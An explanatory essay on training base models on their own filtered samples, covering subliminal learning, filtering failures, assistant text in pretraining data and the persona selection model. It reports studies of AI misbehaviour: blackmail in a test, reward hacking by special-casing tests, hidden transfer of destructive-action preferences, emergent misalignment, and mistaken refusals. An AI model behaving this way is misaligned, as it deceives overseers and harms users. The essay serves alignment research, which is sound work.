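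Hewitt and colleagues even got Llama 2 to follow instructions to some extent without training it. They multiplied its word probabilities by those from three handwritten rules. The rules made an answer more likely to end as it got longer, penalised repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words throughout the answer. The combined model scored 24.4%, about as well as the best narrow training, and removing any one rule lowered the score to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The 15 words included "I", "We" and "should", which the rules made less likely because the base model used them in mistaken refusals. The rules therefore can't explain how an assistant learns which requests to refuse.

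Only some kinds of text have this effect. The models trained on chess games answered almost every request with a chess game. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, trained Mistral 7B on 80,000 ordinary web texts, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 3.73 to 3.57. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote new endings for the texts, training on those endings raised the score to 7.29, above the 6.84 of an official Mistral assistant. GPT-4 was also the judge and may favour its own style, but endings by Claude 3 models raised the score to between 6.45 and 6.87. An assistant's habits evidently show in its writing even when it is only continuing a web page. A base model's own continuations would probably resemble ordinary web text and have little effect.

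Many kinds of fine-tuning make a base model follow instructions, so if a model does this after training on its own samples, that is weak evidence about what the filter selected. It is still good evidence for pretraining's contribution, because a model that can explain how to cook after fine-tuning only on poems must have learned about cooking in pretraining.

An experimenter can separate the two with a control, such as the same base model trained on its own poems. Suppose the base model scores 10 on a test, the poem-trained model 40, the own-sample model 60 and the fully post-trained model 70. The own-sample model recovers 50 of the 60 points between the base and fully post-trained models, so the recovered share is 83%. But training on poems alone recovers half of that gap, so choosing good answers to a wide range of prompts can account for at most a third of it.

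### Deleting examples and replacing them

A filter can also fail to remove a trait. In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied three unwanted traits of Gemini 3 Flash after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example answers. When summarising recent documents, the model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. It also used blackmail in a contrived test and expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong.

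To find out where the traits came from, the team took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with OLMo's original training answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed but depended little on which model wrote the answers.

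The team then looked for the examples responsible for each behavior. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They changed the answers to those prompts separately from the rest.

| Answers to the singled-out prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
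| Gemini | OLMo data | Present |
| OLMo data | Gemini | Absent |
| Deleted with their prompts | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

Replacing 5 to 7% of the answers removed the trait, while deleting the same examples had almost no effect. The team says that after deletion, related behaviour in the other examples "leaks in". Replacement prevents this by showing the model another way to respond.

The researchers had begun with seven explanations for why filtering fails. The table gives their bearing on date confusion and blackmail.

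| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The remaining answers suggest a persona that also has the trait | Still possible |
| The answers identify the model as Gemini, and pretraining taught it what Gemini is like | Simple versions are unlikely, since the three traits behaved differently |
| Unrelated text carries the trait from a teacher with the same starting weights | Unlikely, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights |
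| The prompts don't settle how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, since changing only the answers changed the trait |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, however good the answers are | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The tendency to blackmail seemed to come from many parts of the data. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 safety prompts that either model had refused was enough to increase it. Of the targeted changes, only the one to answers that mentioned dates affected date confusion more than its size would suggest.

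Own-sample training often replaces bad answers instead of deleting them, because the experimenter draws several answers to each prompt and keeps a good one. If no answer passes, the prompt drops out of the training set. This happens most often on prompts where the base model shows the unwanted trait most consistently, so the training set lacks good examples where they are needed. Even when a bad answer is replaced, the effect may be smaller than in the Gemini experiment, where the new answers came from different models with different tendencies.

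### Refusal as the exception

Rosser and Lee ran a companion study on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours to remove, including bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they scored every training example by how much it seemed to contribute to it, deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained again.

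For every behaviour except refusal, this worked about as well as deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the top 10% didn't reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid. Removing all the bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

The scoring methods can work well when a behaviour comes from one distinct part of the data. Rosser and Lee also trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%, while deleting the 6,000 that an AI judge picked out lowered it to zero.

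Training on coding problems alone brought out, to some extent, every behaviour except refusal, much as training on poems had brought out instruction following in older models. Refusal appeared when Rosser and Lee added back the examples their methods had linked to it.

Their explanation is that OLMo 3 already had most of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and training on almost any assistant data brought out the whole persona. This is more plausible because its training before fine-tuning had included assistant-style text. The experiment was also small and trained only a set of added weights. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3.

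If the pattern holds more widely, refusal is one of the most informative behaviours to test after own-sample training. An assistant's tone or layout could come from almost any fine-tuning, but good refusals are more likely to depend on the refusals the filter kept.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering faces a harder problem if harmless text can carry an unwanted trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

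1. A prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any output that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. The experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the number lists without the prompt about cats.
5. The student answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

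The student often names cats more than it did before. When Nief and colleagues used wolves instead, the share of answers mentioning a wolf rose from 8.9% to at most 50.4% with the model's default system prompt (the general instructions it receives before a conversation). The share reached 97.9% when the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing.

The transfer is easier to understand when the teacher's preference comes from fine-tuning. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small shift Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by JΔ. A student that starts from the base model and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by

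η · JᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product of this move with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. Learning the numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and the preference for cats can come along. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Prompting the teacher can have an effect similar to changing its weights. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector.

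Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of only a small added set. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Their wolf result, for example, fell from 50.4% to 12.9% without the usual system prompt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights. They used true base models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two base models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining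 data in a different order, 19% of students passed the same test, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

The weak transfer between different models slightly undermines Google DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning in Gemini, which relied on the models having different starting weights. This transfer still seems too small to be the main explanation in Gemini.

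A stricter filter may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, drawing each number as often as it had appeared first in the teacher's lists. In Pythia, this preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared, and no individual list would look suspicious. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) added an AI auditor to a filter that already removed destructive actions from an agent's records. The auditor rejected only one of 1,200 records, and transfer of the preference for destructive actions didn't fall. The results varied widely between runs, so small effects would be hard to see.

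In own-sample training, teacher and student have the same base model, which is the most favourable condition for subliminal learning. But the student can only acquire traits in which the teacher differs from it. If the base model writes its answers without a guiding prompt, the two are identical, and the samples have no hidden trait to pass on. A guiding prompt or an earlier round of training creates a difference. The student may then pick up any habit that the prompt or the earlier round produced, even if the filter removes every visible example.

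A stronger model used as the filter might also pass on a trait without writing anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called logit-linear selection, in which a teacher with a biased prompt only scores existing preference data, and the student trains on the examples that agree with the teacher. Training a model on its own samples, selected by an outside judge, is similar, although it normally uses single answers instead of preferences between them.

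### Correct answers that teach cheating

The guiding prompt caused a more visible problem in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was incorrect. A model can pass the incorrect test only by *reward hacking*, which here means writing a special case for that test instead of a correct program.

The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to use special cases, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked the final set of 146 by hand. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers without the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When they kept the instruction during training, hacking decreased.

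The filter checked the final programs but not the reasoning before them. In the training set, half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. One passage discussed adding a workaround for the wrong test before arriving at the correct program.

A hypothetical example shows how training on honest answers can increase hacking. Suppose the model's reasoning mentions a workaround in 10% of answers without the special instruction and 60% with it, and the model uses the workaround in half of the answers that mention one. It then hacks in 5% of answers without the instruction and 30% with it. The filter discards the 30% that hack, but 43% of the answers it keeps still mention a workaround. If the trained model mentions workarounds that often and still uses half of them, it hacks in 21% of its answers.

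Training on honest answers should also make the model less likely to use a workaround after mentioning it. If that rate fell from a half to a tenth, hacking would drop to about 4%, slightly below where it started. Whether hacking rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger. This may explain why the same training data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before the training.

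All three of those models hacked more after this training than after training with the instruction left in place. The effect isn't purely subliminal, because it also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the answers. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them, and subliminal learning may have added to it there. Training on the programs without the reasoning would have helped to separate the two causes, but the researchers didn't do this. They also tested only one kind of task.

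GPT-4o-mini is a post-trained model, but the same thing could happen to a base model if the experimenter samples with a guiding prompt and removes it before training, as in context distillation. The kept answers still reflect the prompt in every way the filter doesn't check. Dromedary's prompt encouraged good behaviour, and its training data left out the "internal thoughts". An experimenter who keeps the reasoning should filter it too.

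### Training on another model's answers

Researchers often judge own-sample training by comparing it with training on a stronger model's answers. This comparison can mislead because training on another model's answers may lower a model's scores for reasons unrelated to the quality of those answers.

In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts. Scores on multiple-choice questions and on following precise instructions mostly held up, but some of the models became much worse at mathematics problems that require long reasoning. Qwen models got worse even when the answers came from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

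The models could usually regain most of the loss after a little more training on chat answers they had written before the change, although those answers weren't chosen to teach mathematics. The researchers tentatively suggest that the other model's answers impose an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Training on lists of numbers from another model, which contain no reasoning, did much less damage. Training a model on its own answers in the voice of a pirate also did little harm, except on the test of following precise instructions. So an unusual style isn't enough to cause the problem if the model wrote the text itself.

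In the SelfCodeAlign experiment, CodeQwen1.5-7B did about as well after training on its own answers as after training on GPT-4o's. This result may understate what GPT-4o's answers taught the model, if their style also made its existing skills less reliable. A fairer comparison would briefly train the model trained on GPT-4o's answers on its own earlier answers before testing it.

The models in the 2026 experiments had all been post-trained, so they already had a settled way of reasoning that they could lose. A base model can write in many styles and may suffer less from a new one. But CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B, both base models, also did better when trained on their own answers than on each other's, so the effect probably doesn't disappear in base models.

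## Assistant text already in the pretraining data

A base model may have learned from an assistant's answers before own-sample training begins. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many chatbot conversations on the web, where developers collect text for new base models. Some developers also add instructions with answers near the end of pretraining. If a new base model produces a polite refusal, it may have learned the wording from a web page that quoted ChatGPT, which may in turn have learned it from answers that OpenAI's contractors wrote.

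A successful experiment would still show that the base model could produce the behaviour before fine-tuning, but not that it learned the behaviour by predicting ordinary human text.

Assistant text in the pretraining data can decide the outcome by raising the acceptance rate. Suppose 1% of a base model's responses to a dangerous request are acceptable refusals, and nine in ten of those depend on chatbot text in the pretraining data. With 64 samples, the experimenter has a 47% chance of finding at least one. Without the chatbot text, the acceptance rate would be 0.1% and the chance would fall to 6%.

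Even a small proportion of chatbot text in the pretraining data could make assistant-like answers much easier to find. The whole LIMA training set was about 750,000 tokens. If one token in 10,000 of a six-trillion-token corpus came from chatbots, that would be 600 million tokens, or 800 times as many, though examples scattered through a huge corpus probably teach a model less than concentrated fine-tuning does.

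### Instruction data late in pretraining

The best-documented case is OLMo 3, whose developers publish their data. They did the main pretraining on about six trillion tokens, followed by *midtraining*, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the contents of the midtraining data.

| Material | Share of tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27% | High-quality pages from a general web crawl |
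| Synthetic mathematics | 19% | Mathematical web pages that Qwen3 rewrote |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% | Reddit threads that GPT-4o-mini turned into multiple-choice questions |
| Code | 10% | Educational programs from GitHub |
| Synthetic Python code | 10% | Existing programs in an improved style |
| Reasoning traces | 8% | Worked reasoning by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
| Instructions with answers | 6% | The fine-tuning data of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3 |
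| Scientific PDFs | 5% | Academic papers |

About five sixths of the instruction data comes from Flan, a collection that applies templates to existing benchmark questions and isn't chatbot text. Training on Flan teaches a model to answer when asked, but not to sound like ChatGPT. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's midtraining collection also included Flan, with 17 billion tokens of it. The Tülu 3 data is a bigger concern for an experimenter. It makes up only 1.1% of OLMo 3's midtraining data, but that is 1.1 billion tokens, almost 1,500 times the size of LIMA.

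The developers added this material to prepare the base model for post-training. They also chose the base model's data partly by fine-tuning models trained on several candidate mixes and comparing the results.

Even the human-written web pages went through a filter that favoured assistant-like text. The team trained a program to score pages for quality, using examples of good text that included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They used the scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times.

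This would be hard to notice from the finished model's output. In a test, the team kept the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and the model began printing them in its answers. Its score on school mathematics fell from 49% to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The team therefore replaced the markers with blank lines. A base model that never prints chat markers may therefore still have trained on a great deal of chat.

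Training a model on its own selected outputs can only be as informative as our knowledge of its earlier training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues first taught their model different methods, and reinforcement learning then selected between them. Training OLMo 3 on its own samples could likewise select a manner of answering that its developers had added during midtraining.

### Base models that answer without a template

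Few developers publish their data in such detail, so researchers have looked for signs of assistant text in how base models behave. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition mathematics questions to base models from several families, with no dialogue format or other introduction. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant.

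The Qwen models scored lower with a template than without one. Across five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the question alone, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero.

Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's developers used question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in pretraining. They suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer, which would make a question on its own the prompt most familiar to the model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general.

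This is still an inference, because textbooks and forums also put answers after mathematics questions, and a model trained on more of that material would answer more often without having seen any chatbot text. The test also covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show that Qwen2.5 would refuse a dangerous request without a prompt.

The result affects how to read some experiments on repeated filtering. Xiong and colleagues started from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and changing the template alone might have produced some of the gain they got from filtered training. A similar doubt applies to Internal Coherence Maximization, because the Llama 3.1 and Claude base models may have learned what "helpful and harmless" means partly from text by or about chatbots.

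### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation of why a base model would contain something like an assistant. Predicting text often requires predicting people. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. A model trained on many such texts learns to simulate personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Under the *persona selection model*, post-training selects the Assistant from these personas.

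On this account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a base model gives a helpful, careful persona a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that persona is twice as likely as the others to produce each training answer. After 10 answers, its probability is about 51%, and after 20 it is 99.9%. This is the same Bayesian update as with a guiding prompt, except that the evidence comes from training. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this account, in which fine-tuning only updates these probabilities, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

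The account does explain some odd results. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, it also starts to express a wish to harm people. On this account, writing insecure code unasked is evidence of a malicious or careless character, and such a character would behave badly elsewhere too. If the training prompts are changed to explicitly ask for insecure code, the effect goes away, because writing it is then evidence only of following instructions.

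Lu and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in post-trained models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current speaker is. Pushing a model in the opposite direction makes it respond as if it were not an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controls much of the misbehaviour after bad fine-tuning. The pattern is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

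Some features that researchers find in post-trained models have no counterpart in the base model. Minder and colleagues found that these new features made up less than 1% of the total in one study. But features of this kind often concern refusal, false information or questions about the model's emotions, so even a small percentage could matter a lot for the behaviours that distinguish an assistant. Marks and colleagues also point out that the features reused from the base model may be the easiest to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

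Another result suggests that post-training changes more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns. The researchers wrote a user message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide whether its task was to answer a harmless probability question or to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. They ended the message just before the result and let the model complete the user's sentence. It wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

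Marks and colleagues discuss several readings of such results. On what they call the operating system view, the network only runs a simulation, and the Assistant's traits have leaked into the rest of the simulation. On the opposite view, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate view is that post-training builds a simple router that switches between personas. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch to whichever persona kept each user talking, even though no persona had that aim.

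Training a base model on its own samples could also produce a router. If a filter kept the most engaging answer to each prompt, the selected answers would come from different personas on different prompts, and fine-tuning would train the network to switch between personas depending on the prompt. This switching would be new even though the base model generated every training answer.

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant comes mainly from text about people or text about machines, and there are signs of both. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors", as a human writer would. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think that text about earlier chatbots also shapes current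 assistants, and that the idea of an AI assistant may become more definite with each generation.

### Changing the text about AI

If a base model's idea of an assistant depends on text about AI, changing that text should change how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The training data had the same sources, about 550 billion tokens in all, and differed only in what they removed or added:

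- The unfiltered model kept the ordinary amount of text about AI.
- For the filtered model, the team removed documents with certain AI-related words, about 9% of the main corpus, and repeated other documents to fill the gap.
- For the other two, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the tokens, to the unfiltered data. One set described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations and the other described them behaving well.

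The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. They made synthetic documents about the situations in the questions based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when a prompt cast it as an AI assistant.

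| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model only weakly preferred the aligned choice, and the rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret as a preference for misbehaviour. The drop to 9% is much more convincing, and it also held on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right choice for each situation.

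The team then fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, on the same 270,000 pairs. The modest change to the pretraining data made more difference than this extensive post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model with documents about aligned AI.

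After post-training, the model trained with documents about misaligned AI ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier for post-training to target. Post-training made the model trained with documents about aligned AI slightly worse. They think this is because the safety examples in post-training covered misuse by people, while the test covered AI systems that deceive or seek power.

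The experiment shows that a behaviour the base model already has before own-sample training may come partly from other, post-trained models. A filter that kept only aligned choices would accept 55% of the unfiltered model's answers to the article questions and 91% of those from the model trained with added documents about aligned AI. Both training sets would contain only aligned choices, but in the second case the developers had put much of the behaviour into the base model themselves, using documents written by post-trained models such as GPT-5 Mini. Adding such documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could do this to an existing base model with fairly little extra training.

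The filtered model was still trained on some assistant text. The filter screened for text about AI, so a recipe written by ChatGPT would normally have passed. And as on HHH Eval, the models only had to choose between two finished options.

### Models trained only on old text

The surest way to keep chatbot text out of a base model is to train it on documents from before computers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with a 13-billion-parameter model and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They made it into a conversation partner in three stages:

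1. They fine-tuned the base model on questions and answers drawn from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias.
2. The model answered synthetic prompts, such as requests to summarise a document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the team trained the model on those preferences.
3. They fine-tuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

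The second stage resembles repeatedly training a model on its own samples, with an outside judge. It raised the average rating Claude gave talkie for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on held-out prompts. No chatbot had taught the starting model to write such answers, but the judge strongly influenced the results. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie had begun to answer in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie less true to its period, and they hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future.

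The third stage of talkie's training included a modern assistant's side of the conversation, so the final model is not evidence that old text alone produces an assistant. The pretraining data also contained some later material. The model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, which presumably came from documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. Chat transcripts are much less likely to have got in this way, but nobody can rule out a few.

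In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) kept modern text further away from the answers. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. For fine-tuning, they built answers from old documents and used a program to reject any answer containing a word that wasn't in the source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the questions for a first set of 1,000 examples. The team then fine-tuned TypewriterLM to write questions and used it to build a second set of 287,860. For both sets, they used a language model to choose which examples to keep.

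The vocabulary rule stops a modern model from adding words such as "internet", but a modern judge can still favour old passages that happen to read like a chatbot's answers. Also, the answers TypewriterLM was trained on came from historical documents, not from its own samples. Luo and colleagues report that the resulting models compare well with other historical models that had more help from modern ones.

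If an old-text model failed to become an assistant, the failure would be hard to interpret, because these models are weaker in general. On a set of easy science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8% before any fine-tuning, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B base model scored 77.4%. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation, so an experimenter could give both models the same prompts and filter and compare their acceptance rates. Talkie would still be at a disadvantage, because machine-scanned books are full of errors and contain nothing about modern life. The difference in acceptance rates would therefore overstate what chatbot text contributes.

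### Base models from before ChatGPT

Older base models are a useful compromise, since they learned from the modern web before chatbot conversations spread across it. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so ChatGPT's answers weren't in its training data and can't explain how close it came to an early InstructGPT after training on its own samples. They also can't explain why Askell and colleagues' 2021 models often avoided harmful behaviour with a prompt that showed no refusals. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* similarly notes that the first proper chatbot had no earlier examples of its persona to learn from.

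Pretraining on earlier web text was therefore enough for basic instruction following and some caution, when the prompt or seed tasks included a little human writing. There is weaker evidence that it was enough for refusing the right requests and answering the rest, because neither experiment examined this in detail.

LLaMA-65B, the base model behind Dromedary, also belongs in this group. Meta released it in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, so its training data can't have included much ChatGPT text. OLMo 3's midtraining included 14 billion tokens of instructions and reasoning traces, and web pages collected as late as June 2025. Dromedary's gain in harmlessness is therefore better evidence about ordinary web text than the same gain from OLMo 3 would be, even though Dromedary's prompt supplied some stock assistant phrases.

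The OLMo 3 team ran midtraining on one of its candidate mixes with and without the instructions and reasoning traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the average score on base-model tests from 48.8% to 50.7%, and the mathematics score from 43.1% to 48.7%. Those tests didn't cover refusals or conversation. An experimenter could sample both models on the same harmful and harmless requests to measure how much the instructions and traces raise the acceptance rate, although both models would still have been trained on chatbot text from the web.
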